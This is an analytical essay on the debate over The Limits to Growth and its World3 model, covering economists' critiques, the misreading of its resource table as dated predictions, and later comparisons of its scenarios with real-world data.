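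That was a defensible judgement in 1972, but it does not justify the step. A technology that spreads slowly and with delays would look more like a ramp, and it might keep improving after people adopted it. The critics needed evidence about rates. If output grows by 3 percent a year and pollution per unit falls by 2 percent, total pollution still doubles in about 70 years. Whether growth ends in a pollution crisis depends on which rate is higher, and neither the MIT nor the Sussex runs could establish that.

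Kneese and Riker did not think their objection refuted the warning. In the same testimony, they conceded that carbon dioxide emissions might set "relatively firm long-term limits".

### Nordhaus against World2

In 1973 William Nordhaus of Yale published the best-known attack by an economist. He criticized World2, whose equations Forrester had printed in full. The title, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", states the main charge. He argued that a computer model is not necessarily better than the mental models it replaces unless it is accurate, and that Forrester's model offered "a spurious and misleading precision". He also objected that World2 treated population poorly and left out technical progress and substitution between resources.

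Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread World2's population equations. The model sets the birth rate by multiplying together the separate effects of food, living standards, crowding and pollution. They argued that Nordhaus had compared one of these effects with national statistics, which reflect all of them at once. The point is sound in principle, but it helps Forrester less than it seems to, because the same statistics cannot confirm a single effect either. Forrester still had no data sources to show for most of the model's relationships.

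Bardi thinks Nordhaus's attack was also aimed broadly at *The Limits to Growth*. Many readers took it that way, and MacNeil describes it as a response to that book. But Nordhaus had tested the equations of World2, the model in *World Dynamics*. In August 1972, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries published an article in *Nature* whose title suggested that "social feedback" might give hope for the future. They also analyzed *World Dynamics*, but according to Hecox their work was widely reported as showing a flaw in "the M.I.T. models".

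Nordhaus was more generous in an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*. When asked why American economists were attacking the book so fiercely, he said the MIT group's real contribution was trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had only sensed.

### Is the result sensitive?

In 1972 the MIT team said that growth followed by collapse appeared "under all the assumptions we have tested so far". In a sensitivity analysis published in 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh called the model "very sensitive", and MacNeil notes that many other critics said it was very sensitive to small changes in its numbers. Both findings can be true, depending on which numbers one changes.

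A single resource is enough to show this. Take a stock that would last 250 years at the present rate of use, which is what World3 assumes for 1970. If use grows at a constant rate r, the stock lasts ln(1 + 250r) / r years:

| Change | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Use grows 4% a year | 60 years |
| The same growth, with twice the stock | 76 years |
| Original stock, use grows 2% a year | 90 years |
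| Original stock, use stays constant | 250 years |
| Original stock, use shrinks 0.4% a year | It never runs out |

Doubling the stock of ore delays exhaustion by only 16 years, so even a large error in estimating the stock makes little difference. A modest but lasting change in the rate of use matters much more, and below a certain rate the ore never runs out. World3 is far more complicated than this, but the technological runs in the 1972 book mostly changed amounts, by doubling resources or quartering pollution, whereas critics who added continuous progress changed rates.

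World3 is also hard to test because its inputs can be changed in so many combinations. Its 400-odd constants and initial values form about 80,000 pairs, and far more groups of three. Hayes notes that the modellers did not statistically analyse the errors in these values.

The modellers also made choices about the form of the equations. When Hayes rebuilt the program, he found that food, health services, pollution and crowding each affect life expectancy, and that the modellers multiplied the four effects together, though they could have added them. With multiplication, a complete loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero regardless of the other three factors, so the program also keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Neither method is obviously wrong, but they can give very different results, and a test that varies only the constants cannot detect this difference.

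In *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel, the authors made a more cautious claim than they had in 1972. They wrote that overshoot and collapse had been "by far the most frequent outcome" in thousands of runs over the years. This claim is still easy to misread, because the modellers chose which runs to make, so the share that ended in collapse is not the probability of a collapse.

### Nordhaus returns in 1992

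After the sequel appeared, Nordhaus (1992) re-examined the model in *Lethal Model 2*, using a computer program that the authors supplied. He thanked both Meadowses for comments. He found seven changes to the model, including faster soil erosion, lower birth rates and lower resource use per unit of output. The modellers also now let society invest capital in pollution control. He considered the new version virtually identical to the old one.

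He then did what the MIT team had asked of its critics and offered an alternative. In his model the economy produces output from labour, land, resources and capital. Land is fixed, and people use up half a percent of the remaining resources each year. Population grows by 1 percent a year, so each worker has less and less land, which costs 0.2 percent a year. The shrinking supply of resources costs another 0.05 percent. With his figures for how much each input contributes, the result comes down to one line:

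yearly growth in output per person = 1.25 × (yearly technical progress − 0.25%)

Without technical progress, people slowly become poorer. But Nordhaus put historical progress in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent a year, four to eight times the rate needed to prevent this. He concluded that changing one assumption reverses the argument. Societies that progress at just below that rate decay to extinction, while those just above it grow richer indefinitely.

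The arithmetic is right, but the two societies would be hard to tell apart over the period that World3 covers. At 0.2 percent technical progress, just below the threshold, output per person would take about 1,100 years to halve. At 0.3 percent, it would rise by about 6 percent in a century.

His model also cannot overshoot. Resource use falls smoothly from the first year, with no delays, so nothing can build up and then crash. Overshoot was the book's central claim, but Nordhaus mostly ignored it and saw it as an unsurprising property of large systems of equations. He makes a good case that technical progress can outweigh scarce land and minerals, provided other inputs can replace them, but his model does not show what happens when a society responds too late.

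He was frank about that proviso. The calculation assumes that enough capital and labour can always make up for a shortage of minerals. If production needs some minimum amount of a resource, and technology does not improve, decline is unavoidable. He listed four such "lethal conditions":

- an essential resource that runs out
- food production that depends on a fixed amount of land
- a population that grows whenever incomes rise
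- a pollutant that accumulates towards a catastrophic threshold

He wrote that World3 had all four and that none of the book's sensitivity runs removed them. But he added that critics would have gone too far if they had said the pessimistic scenario could not happen. Prices would not save such a world, because a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

The fourth condition deserves more attention than it received. Suppose nature removes a fixed fraction of a pollutant each year. If emissions per unit of output never fall, there is a highest level of output that keeps the pollutant below its threshold:

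highest sustainable output = removal rate × threshold / emissions per unit of output

Nordhaus tried this with carbon dioxide. He supposed that doubling its concentration, which would add about 600 billion tons of carbon to the air, would be catastrophic. Carbon stays in the air for about 120 years, so at that level natural processes would remove 5 billion tons a year. Since only two-thirds of emissions remain in the air at first, the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year without exceeding that level. In 1992 it emitted about 6 billion. If emissions per unit of output did not fall, the economy could grow by only about a quarter from its size at the time.

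He stressed that nobody had shown these premises to be realistic, but recognised that only technology that reduces the pollutant would help. His historical figures measure how much more output people get from the same labour, land and capital, and growth of that kind could bring the threshold closer. His strongest evidence therefore applies to the standard run, where dwindling resources end growth, and has little bearing on the runs that end in pollution.

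The paper also made an argument from mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different results. Nordhaus built a small model of population and food that behaves this way, and he doubted that anyone, author or critic, fully understood World3. In his chaotic case, the workforce roughly quadruples each generation while land is plentiful, much faster than the world's population was growing in 1970. The example is a good reason to be modest about such models, but he did not show that World3 itself is chaotic.

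### Which criticisms reach World3

People often aimed criticisms at "the MIT model" without saying which one, or whether they meant a model at all.

| Criticism | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| The relationships have no data behind them | World2 above all. World3 in part: the team looked for data but did not analyse the errors |
| Technology improves only in steps | World3's pollution control, recycling, erosion control and unconventional farm yields, but not its health care, birth control or resource discovery |
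| All pollution is one substance, and the world is one region | Both models |
| Nobody can check the equations | The popular book, until 1974 |
| Gold, mercury and other metals should have run out by now | Only the book's table of resource lifetimes |

The last charge appears in the comment by the economist Robert Stavins that accompanies Nordhaus's paper. World3 has no gold or mercury in it.

Nordhaus overstated his case in places. He wrote that the 1972 version allowed no pollution abatement, but several of its runs cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter. The model did lack any way for society to choose abatement and pay for it. He also wrote that abundant inputs could not replace scarce land, although in World3 farmers can grow more food on the same land by using more fertiliser. Lumping all minerals together makes the model optimistic in one respect, because it lets any mineral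 replace any other at no cost.

The modellers' own doubts were in some ways more damaging. Donella Meadows listed hers in *Groping in the Dark*, a 1982 book on the first decade of global modelling. She had great confidence in the basic qualitative conclusions and slightly less in the structure of feedback loops. Some of the numbers were well-known constants, but others were "pure guesses", perhaps of only the right order of magnitude. She also named three structural assumptions that she considered dubious and important enough to worry about.

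One assumption was that each additional unit of capital adds the same output, however much capital there already is. In reality each additional factory probably adds less than the one before, which would slow growth. Another was that industrial investment receives only what is left after other uses. The third was that labour contributes very little to output.

The second of these is central to the standard run, in which industry collapses because too little capital is left to replace worn-out machines. A society that noticed this might cut consumption to keep its factories running. Nordhaus did not pursue the first in his critique. He used a fixed ratio of capital to output in his own model, noted that the MIT team did too, and called the assumption "of little importance".

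World3's treatment of mining has a related oddity. The share of capital used for extraction depends on how much of the original stock is left, not on how much ore industry currently uses. If manufacturers learned to make the same goods with half the metal, the stock would last longer, but mining would still take the same share of capital at any given stage of depletion.

### What each side conceded

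The MIT team admitted from the start that its model was imperfect and unfinished. This admission did little to weaken its case, since the team also said that further revisions would probably not change the broad conclusions. It did concede some details. By 2004 it acknowledged that it had not included technical progress fast enough to solve every problem automatically, explaining that it did not believe such progress would happen by itself or through "the unaided operation of 'the market'". Hayes describes the changes in both later editions as subtle.

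*Beyond the Limits* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person, and claimed that this could provide the material comfort of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus observed that average income in the rich countries was about $20,000, some 58 times as much. Dennis Meadows replied privately that Nordhaus had misinterpreted the passage, and that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Even with that correction, it was too low by a factor of 11. The error is not evidence about whether overshoot is likely, but an economist will check a number like this first.

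The critics conceded more than the titles of their work suggest. Freeman called the model one of the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science. Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, warned readers not to conclude from its criticisms that they could "sit back and relax". Stavins thought overshoot and collapse quite possible for some living resources. Once a species falls below a minimum number, too few of its members find mates, and it can die out even if hunting stops. He suggested this was happening to the blue whale, which had been illegal to hunt since 1965. He also credited the 1972 book with prompting leading economists to study resource depletion.

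Outsiders could eventually run World3, and the authors have a better record on this than the launch suggests. The team wrote it in a programming language that worked on other people's computers. Hecox contrasts this with the Club of Rome's second world model, which was tied to a particular machine and so was extremely difficult to replicate. Nordhaus praised the 1974 technical report as extremely careful documentation, unlike that of most models. But he found the program hard to follow, and for the 1992 version he had to work out the equations from the code because the published writings did not contain them. Hayes used a ready-made version on a desktop computer in the early 1990s and later put his own translation on the web.

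Running the model could only show what followed from its assumptions, so it did not end the dispute. In the comments printed with Nordhaus's paper, the economist Martin Weitzman asked why intelligent people still disagreed so strongly if the question was empirical. He thought the two sides had learned from different cases. Ecologists study algae, anchovies and foxes and find a limit to growth every time, while economists study the past two centuries of human history, in which people overcame one obstacle after another.

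Weitzman found the economists' view convincing but was uneasy about how sure they were. Classical economists had expected growth to stop, and within about a century economists had completely reversed that view, so he saw no reason they could not reverse themselves again. His own best guess about growth in the twenty-first century was close to Nordhaus's, with a wider margin of error.

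## How scenarios came to be remembered as failed predictions

According to Pacific Standard's *The Fallacy of Endless Economic Growth*, the error that critics most often attribute to *The Limits to Growth* concerns a table in the second chapter and has little to do with World3. The table lists 19 minerals and fuels and how long each would last. Many people read it as a schedule of when the world would run out, and once the dates had passed, they concluded that the whole book had failed.

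### The table and its formula

Meadows and colleagues used US Bureau of Mines figures for each resource's known reserves around 1970 and the amount the world used each year. Dividing the reserves by annual use gives the static index, the number of years the reserves would last if use stayed constant. For petroleum, with known reserves of 455 billion barrels, the index was 31 years.

But use was growing, so the authors also calculated the exponential index. Suppose the world uses an amount C this year and has s years' worth in reserve, which makes the reserve s × C. If use grows at a constant rate r, then:

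total use over the next y years = C × (e^(ry) − 1) / r

The reserve runs out when this total equals s × C. C cancels out, and solving for y gives:

y = ln(rs + 1) / r

Petroleum use was growing by 3.9 percent a year. If that growth continued, reserves that would last 31 years at a constant rate of use would run out in ln(1 + 0.039 × 31) / 0.039 ≈ 20 years. That gives 1992 when counted from the book's publication in 1972, or 1990 when counted from 1970, the year of the data. Critics have used both dates.

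Known reserves are only the deposits that people have found and can extract profitably with current methods. Estimates usually rise as prospectors find more and methods improve, as the physicist Graham Turner (2008) explains in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. Meadows and colleagues allowed for this by including another column for reserves five times as large. Petroleum then lasts ln(0.039 × 155 + 1) / 0.039 ≈ 50 years, or until about 2020.

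| Resource | Static index (years) | Yearly growth in use | Exponential index (years) | The same with five times the reserves (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 13 | 2.6% | 13 | 41 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |

In the table's exponential index column, ten of the 19 resources run out within 30 years, but in the column that assumes five times the reserves, only gold does. The table also makes a small mistake by listing 13 years for mercury under both constant and growing use. Growing use must exhaust a reserve sooner, and the formula gives 11 years.

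None of these numbers came from World3, which has only a single generalised resource. The formula leaves out prices, substitutes and new mining methods. In the same chapter, *The Limits to Growth* describes a separate model of one metal, chromium, that includes all three. As chromium becomes scarce in that model, its price rises and manufacturers switch to other metals, so use slows and mining ends after about 125 years, compared with 95 years under the exponential index. The book calls the longer figure more realistic, so it evidently does not present the index as its best forecast.

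### How the dates spread

The confusion between the table and the model began within weeks. In their April 1972 review, Passell and colleagues wrote that in the standard run, reserves of silver, tungsten and mercury "are exhausted within 40 years", although World3 does not model silver. But they gave no date for oil, and their 40 years would have ended in 2012. Later defenders of the book have exaggerated the review's error. Turner quoted the sentence correctly in 2008, but Turner (2014) wrote that the reviewers had claimed many resources would run out by about 1990.

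Bardi places the turning point in October 1989, when Ronald Bailey, the science editor of *Forbes*, attacked Forrester and the book. According to Bailey, *The Limits to Growth* had set 1981 as the date by which gold would be gone, 1985 for mercury, 1987 for tin, 1990 for zinc, 1992 for petroleum, and 1993 for natural gas, copper and lead. Every date except the one for natural gas is 1972 plus the resource's exponential index, even for mercury, whose index was miscalculated. The index for natural gas is 22 years, which would give 1994.

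A writer who repeats that slip has probably copied the list instead of consulting the book. Pacific Standard's article defending the book gives 1993 as a date the table suggested for natural gas.

Bardi believes that Stavins took his list of failed predictions, printed beside Nordhaus's 1992 paper, straight from Bailey, but the details do not fit well. Stavins included silver, which is missing from Bailey's list as Bardi quotes it, and he listed natural gas as having eight years left. He may have used the table himself or followed somebody else, so the misreading probably had more than one source.

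By then some versions had lost any connection with the table. Donella Meadows (2012) collected four examples in a 1995 column. Three appeared in 1992, when the sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, gave journalists a reason to recall the first book. The fourth came from a book by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook. Meadows had once asked him how to stop the rumour, and he had told her that journalists looked up old articles in a computer database, so every repetition added an entry and made the rumour stronger. He said all she could do was wait until someone repeated it and then get a correction into the database. After he repeated the rumour in his book, she wrote the column as that correction.

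Turner lists more false claims about *The Limits to Growth* in scientific journals, an economics textbook, children's educational material and a lecture at the Royal Society of Arts. In *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* (2000), Matthew Simmons, an energy adviser to George W. Bush, discussed one from a *Foreign Affairs* article that Greenpeace attributes to Amy Myers Jaffe and Robert Manning. The Tyee (2008), a Canadian news site, corrected another by a newspaper columnist.

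| Later claim | What the 1972 book has |
|---|---|
| Cato Institute, 1992: modern society would perish by the 1980s | Growth reaches its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years" |
| Easterbrook, 1995: petroleum would run out by the 1990s | Known reserves last 20 years if use keeps growing, or 50 with five times the reserves |
| Jaffe and Manning, 2000: only 550 billion barrels of oil remained, and they would run out by 1990 | 455 billion barrels of "known global reserves" |
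| Moffatt and colleagues, 2001: humans and most other life would die out by about 2195 | Runs that end in 2100, with a smaller population in the collapse runs |
| United Nations Environment Programme, 2002: the world would collapse by 2000 | In the standard run, growth stops "well before the year 2100" |
| Newspaper columnist, 2008: zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and natural gas would be "completely gone by 1992" | Most important resources "will be extremely costly" in 100 years if trends continue |

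The changes all make the book more alarming. Writers treated known reserves as all the oil that remained and dropped the assumption that use would grow. Donella Meadows did not think bad scholarship could explain this, since nobody cited her team's optimistic runs to accuse it of being too cheerful. She thought people wanted the warning to be wrong. That is a good explanation for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but a poor one for the United Nations Environment Programme, which had no obvious reason to ridicule the book. A date is also easier to remember and repeat than an assumption, for critics and supporters alike.

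Tracing quotations can show that a writer misreported the book, and sometimes whom the writer copied, but not how many readers were misled. Donella Meadows, Bardi and Turner looked for wrong quotations and did not gather a comparable sample of accurate ones, so their collections do not show what share of writers got the book wrong. Bardi says Bailey's list appears on the Internet thousands of times, but he gives no count. Some of the people who read it there had presumably already dismissed the book.

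### A collapse "around 2010"

The date of the collapse also shifted as people retold it. In the summer of 2012, the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg wrote in *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now* (2012) that the book had predicted a collapse "just after 2010", but he conceded that it might be too soon to call this definitively false. That autumn, The Wilson Quarterly's *Revisiting an alarmist classic* (2012) summarised his essay without the concession, giving the date as "around 2010" and describing the world as "safely past its predicted expiration date".

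Earlier the same year, Common Dreams (2012), a progressive news site, had reported that the 1972 study was still on track and that a global economic collapse might occur in 2030. The report relied on Turner's work, but Turner's 2008 paper puts the collapse around mid-century. The report did keep the condition that people fail to change course.

These dates all come from the standard run. Its time axis is deliberately vague, but readers can still estimate years from it with a ruler. People also disagree about the date because a collapse takes decades. In Lomborg's reading, food per person peaks in 2010 and then falls by 70 percent. In 1972, Passell and colleagues described the same run as showing income per person falling from around 2020 and population starting to fall a few decades later.

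### Borrowed predictions

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist whose 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* warned of mass famine, made some of the predictions that people held against *The Limits to Growth*. In a television interview in the late 1960s, he said that "sometime in the next fifteen years, the end will come", and explained that he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity. Ehrlich did not help write *The Limits to Growth*, which made no such claim.

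Ehrlich's fifteen-year deadline, set in the late 1960s, fell in the early 1980s. The Cato Institute's version, in which society perishes by the 1980s, therefore fits his deadline much better than it fits anything in the book. This match is what one would expect if people remembered the period's environmental warnings as a single prophecy, though it does not prove that the Cato writer had Ehrlich in mind.

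Lomborg presented Ehrlich's lost bet with Julian Simon about metal prices as a contest between mainstream economists and the "Limits to Growth camp", although none of the book's authors had taken part in it. An article in *The Nation*, quoted in Jonah Sinick's (2013) *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, defends the book against the charge of hysteria but says that "hysterics" took it up, with Ehrlich the clearest example. In a comment below *The Limits to Growth: common misconceptions*, a blog post that checks common accusations against the book, a self-described neo-Malthusian wrote that it was hard to say whether Ehrlich's lost bet or the Club of Rome study had hurt their movement more.

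Meadows and colleagues had little control over what admirers said about *The Limits to Growth*, but they chose to quote other people's deadlines in it. The introduction opens with a 1969 statement by U Thant, the United Nations Secretary-General, that UN members had "perhaps ten years left" to bring problems such as pollution and population growth under control. The section on pollution opens with a passage reporting that many people now measured the remaining life of the biosphere in decades. Meadows and colleagues endorsed neither figure and presented U Thant's deadline as a question to investigate. Still, a reader who leafed through the book would have met these deadlines before the book's own, more cautious statements.

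### Who was to blame

Lomborg dismisses the authors' disclaimers as "sophistry". He argues that how they presented the book and how people understood it made it obvious that it contained clear predictions. How people understood it is weak evidence, since people can misunderstand a book, and many did. *Time*, for instance, opened its report on the study by describing cold furnaces in Pittsburgh and a few plague survivors farming the Los Angeles freeways.

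His first reason has more merit. Meadows and colleagues described the exponential index as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth in use continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that growth rate. Only after the table did they add a proper caveat, that actual availability will depend on factors "much more complicated" than either index can express. That is true, but it does not tell the reader in which direction the index is likely to be wrong. Since known reserves usually grow, the index will usually be too short, and they could have said so beside the table.

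Lomborg used the table selectively. By the exponential index, he counted 12 of the 19 resources as due to run out before 2012. With five times the reserves, the count drops to two, gold and mercury, and he mentioned the longer figures only for those two. He also wrote that gold would "certainly" be gone by 1999, but *The Limits to Growth* never claimed that certainty.

*Foreign Affairs* published several replies to him as *Is Growth Good?* (2012). In one, Dennis Meadows wrote that the table merely presented data from the Bureau of Mines and other sources, and that the numbers had "no connection to our scenarios". This is mostly right, but Meadows and his coauthors had calculated the exponential index themselves. They had also told readers to look at the static index column to see that World3's 250-year supply of resources was optimistic. Meadows added that later editions omitted the table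 without affecting the results. The first of these appeared in 1992, three years after Bailey's list.

Dennis Meadows also quoted Simmons's claim that *The Limits to Growth* never mentioned running out of anything by 2000. This is wrong too, as Lomborg noticed. *The Limits to Growth* quoted an official American report saying that silver, tin and uranium "may be in short supply" by the turn of the century. It also warned, in its own words, of "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. Neither statement predicted that the world would collapse or use up its oil, but readers who vaguely remembered a warning of something bad by 2000 were right that the book contained one.

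Sympathisers contributed to the misreading of the scenarios as predictions. Frances Beinecke, who led an American environmental group, defended the environmental movement against Lomborg but agreed with him that the Club of Rome's worst forecasts had not come true. Two other defenders, John and Mary Ellen Harte, cited an article that found the model's results "almost exactly on course" as of 2008. Jacobs and Likaj, who praised the book in 2022, say the team used its models to "forecast" a collapse, though only if prevailing patterns continue.

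Jørgen Randers, one of the book's authors, was no more consistent. In his reply to Lomborg he rightly called the claim about oil a straw man. But he also claimed a success for the standard run, saying that world population was about six billion in 2000, "as forecast." In 1972 he and his colleagues had said their model was too simple to predict, for example, the 1993 population within a few percent, and elsewhere in the book they had written of the seven billion people expected by 2000. If the authors count runs as forecasts when they turn out well, they can hardly object when critics do the same with runs that turn out badly.

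The blame therefore differs from claim to claim. Critics deserve most of it for the supposed prediction that oil would run out in 1992, because they ignored the column beside the one they were quoting. The authors deserve a good part too, because they printed exact-looking lifetimes that they did not believe. They deserve very little for the supposed prediction of collapse by 2000. The dispute over 2010 falls somewhere in between, because the standard run does show a downturn early in this century, though the authors said not to rely on the timing.

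### Sinick's reading

Sinick read the book in 2013 for a project called "Can we know what to do about AI?" and found it very different from its reputation. Sinick thought both critics and sympathisers had misrepresented it. In Sinick's reading, the book made "very few, if any, strong claims", qualified its statements carefully and did not look naive even four decades later. Sinick also compared it to the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, because both tried to deal with a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that might arrive with little notice.

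Sinick's preliminary review is right about dates and quantities, on which the authors were far more careful than their critics allow, but it is too generous about the main conclusion. Sinick summarises that conclusion as a likely collapse of society by 2100 if the use of resources keeps growing exponentially, which is already a strong claim. The authors called an uncontrollable decline "the most probable result" of continued growth, and said that growth "will certainly stop" within a century. Sinick thought their remarks suggested that they meant the scenarios as thought experiments, but people do not usually describe the outcome of a thought experiment as probable or certain.

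The "if" softens this less than Sinick implies, because a condition weakens a warning only to the extent that people doubt the condition will hold. *The Limits to Growth* said that the vast majority of policymakers seemed to be pursuing goals inconsistent with its findings. A reader in 1972 who believed both that and the first conclusion had good reason to expect a collapse.

Some hostile readers understood this. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, a critical article from 2012, quotes the sentence about the most probable result and paraphrases it as "a massive population crash in a starving, polluted, depleted world". The paraphrase is blunter than the original, but it describes what Meadows and colleagues were warning about much more fairly than any list of dates when gold and oil would run out.

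## Comparisons of the projections with later data

The quarrel over dates did not settle whether the world had followed any of the book's curves. As of 2008, Turner knew of no one who had compared independent data with the original runs. He suspected that false claims about the book had discouraged people from trying.

### Turner's comparison

Turner gathered data for 1970 to 2000 on the eight quantities plotted in the 1972 graphs. The modellers had calibrated World3 on data ending in 1970, so the later years were a fair test in that respect. Turner scaled most of the series to agree with the model in 1970 and compared them with the standard run, the stabilised run, and a run he called "comprehensive technology", which combines the technical remedies from the book's other runs.

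For each quantity he worked out how far the run was from the data in 2000, and how far its rate of change was from the observed rate. He put differences of up to 20 percent in the value, or 50 percent in the rate, down to uncertainty. To cover the whole period he used the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD):

NRMSD = √(average of (run − data)²) / average of the data

An NRMSD of 0.1 means the run is typically off by a tenth of the quantity's average size. The table gives his percentage differences for 2000, which are positive where the run was too high.

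| Quantity | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised run | Standard run, rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| Birth rate | 15 | 5 | −30 | −15 |
| Death rate | 40 | −10 | 0 | 70 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to 30 | −10 to 20 | 80 to 415 |
| Services per person | −5 to 30 | 35 to 80 | 45 to 90 | 25 to 470 |
| Food per person | −5 | 100 | 25 | −30 |
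| Industrial output per person | 5 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Pollution | 15 | −55 | −55 | 80 |

The standard run clearly fits best of the three. Turner went further and wrote that it matched nearly all the data well within the uncertainty, in both size and trend. The last column does not support his claim about trends, since the death rate, resources and pollution all miss his 50 percent limit, and services miss it on some measures. The perfect score for population also arises because the run has too many births and too many deaths, and these errors cancel out.

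Some of the agreement was easy to achieve. If population had kept growing at its 1970 rate of 2.1 percent a year, it would have ended the century about a tenth above the true figure, which is within Turner's margin even though the calculation includes no limits to growth. The match on industrial output is more impressive. If output had kept growing at its earlier rate of 7 percent a year, it would have risen more than sevenfold by 2000, far more than it did, whereas the standard run came within 5 percent of actual output per person.

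*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner 2014) extended most of the data to 2010 and reached the same conclusion. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and the population shrinks by half a billion a decade from about 2030. Turner thought the early stages of collapse might already be under way, and that preparing for it could matter more than trying to avoid it. But his industrial data stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis that he suspected was the first sign of collapse.

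The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, did not believe Turner's projection of collapse. He promised that, unless the collapse came even faster than Turner projected, "I'll be around to eat humble pie in 2016". He reposted the piece a year later and reopened the discussion. The steep fall in industrial output did not happen. Death rates did rise in 2020 and 2021, but because of a pandemic, which World3 does not model.

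### Which scenario fits best

Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with data available in 2019, first in a Harvard master's thesis written under the name Branderhorst, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), and then in a journal article of the same title (Herrington, 2021). Turner supervised the thesis. Herrington expected the standard run to fit the data best again, but it did not.

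The comparison used the 2004 version of World3 and added a fourth scenario, which has twice the standard run's resources and collapses from pollution. It also added two quantities, human welfare and the ecological footprint, making ten in all. Herrington kept Turner's measures and margins and counted how often each scenario came closest to the data:

| Scenario (2004 version) | Times closest | What happens in it |
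|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 4 | Collapse from scarce resources |
| Doubled resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | 7 | Decline from the rising cost of technology, without collapse |
| Stabilised world | 3 | No collapse, and welfare stays high |
| None | 2 | |

The counts add up to 22 because each of the many ties counts for every scenario involved. For resources, the four scenarios' curves were still nearly identical. Herrington warns in her thesis that a few more years of data could overturn the ranking, so a score of seven against six, or even against four, means very little. Yet the two leading scenarios describe quite different futures, since only one ends in collapse.

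*Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) changed the model's parameters to fit the data better, rather than asking which existing run fitted best. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted 35 selected parameters to reduce the total NRMSD against eight sets of data. The biggest relative changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. In the resulting run, most quantities peak higher than in the standard run, some of them a few years later, and then collapse for lack of resources. The standard run is the closest of the 1972 scenarios to this recalibrated run.

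Turner and Nebel's team favour the scenario in which scarce resources cause a collapse, while Herrington's data most closely match two others, a collapse caused by pollution and a decline without collapse. Part of the disagreement comes from their methods. Turner tested the 1972 runs against data from 1970 onwards. Herrington tested runs from a model that its makers had already recalibrated with two more decades of data, which left a shorter period for telling the scenarios apart and made the technology run more optimistic. Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data. We can't tell from the data which of them is right, because the scenarios had barely diverged.

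### Why growth data cannot test the collapse

Turner answered people who thought the book had predicted a collapse by 2000 by noting that every run in it still shows a growing world economy in that year. This is a good answer, but it also means that the first thirty years could not show whether the collapse would come. Similarly, if an analyst predicts that a company's sales will grow for ten years and then crash, nine years of growth fit that forecast no better than a forecast of continued growth.

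World3's own numbers show that the data were far from the part of the projections that matters, the turn from growth to decline. Two mechanisms cause that turn, and both are weak until late in the model run.

| Mechanism | When it becomes serious in World3 | Where Turner's data stood in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining takes capital away from industry | Takes 5% of capital until about half the resources are gone, then 60% by the time a quarter is left | 76 to 91% of resources left |
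| Pollution shortens lives | Cuts life expectancy by 10% at 40 times the 1970 level | 2.7 times the 1970 level |

Neither mechanism had started to matter, so Turner's comparison would have come out much the same even if the modellers had got both badly wrong. He acknowledged this problem, writing that full confirmation would require either an actual collapse or good independent evidence for the model's thresholds.

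In 2014 he looked for such evidence in the oil industry. The share of capital that producers tie up is roughly one divided by their energy return, which is the number of units of energy they get back for each unit they use. Estimates of the energy return for oil were between 10 and 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10 percent, close to the share in World3 when half the resource is left. The check was sensible, but it mostly confirms the flat part of the curve. For extraction to take half of all capital, as it does in World3 when 30 percent of the resources remain, the energy return would have to fall to 2.

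The rival scenarios also made the test weak. Both assume sweeping changes in policy or technology in the 1970s that nobody made, so their poor fit to the data is not surprising. Turner tested World3 only against other runs of World3, not against a model in which technology improves steadily and growth continues, the kind of model the economists had been proposing since 1973.

Refitting the model does not solve this. Turner observed that his series were so smooth that a simple curve with one bend describes most of them. Eight such curves need 24 numbers, three each, and Nebel's team had 35 parameters to adjust. The parameters cannot move freely, because they all feed into the same linked equations, but a close fit is still much less surprising than it sounds. The fitted model also keeps the original's structure, which critics had said for decades makes collapse hard to avoid. dcomerf (2012)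 wrote in *Limits To Growth*, a letter to *New Scientist*, that if output always needs fixed amounts of certain inputs, a modeller can make the system collapse however plentiful those inputs are.

Nebel and colleagues seem to have understood the limits of their method. Posts under home.social's *#environmentalcollapse* quote a passage that places the collapse between 2024 and 2030, followed by a warning that the recalibration is "only valid for the rising edge". They explain that World3 holds many social and economic relationships constant, although people would rearrange them in a collapse. That is a good reason not to trust the curves after the peak. It also casts some doubt on the peak itself, since people may start to rearrange those relationships before they reach it.

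An earlier recalibration, from 2015, gave more hopeful results. According to Herrington's thesis, Pasqualino and colleagues found that societies had spent more on reducing pollution, raising food yields and providing services than the doubled-resources scenario assumes. They did not run their version into the future, so their work does not show whether those differences were enough to prevent the collapse.

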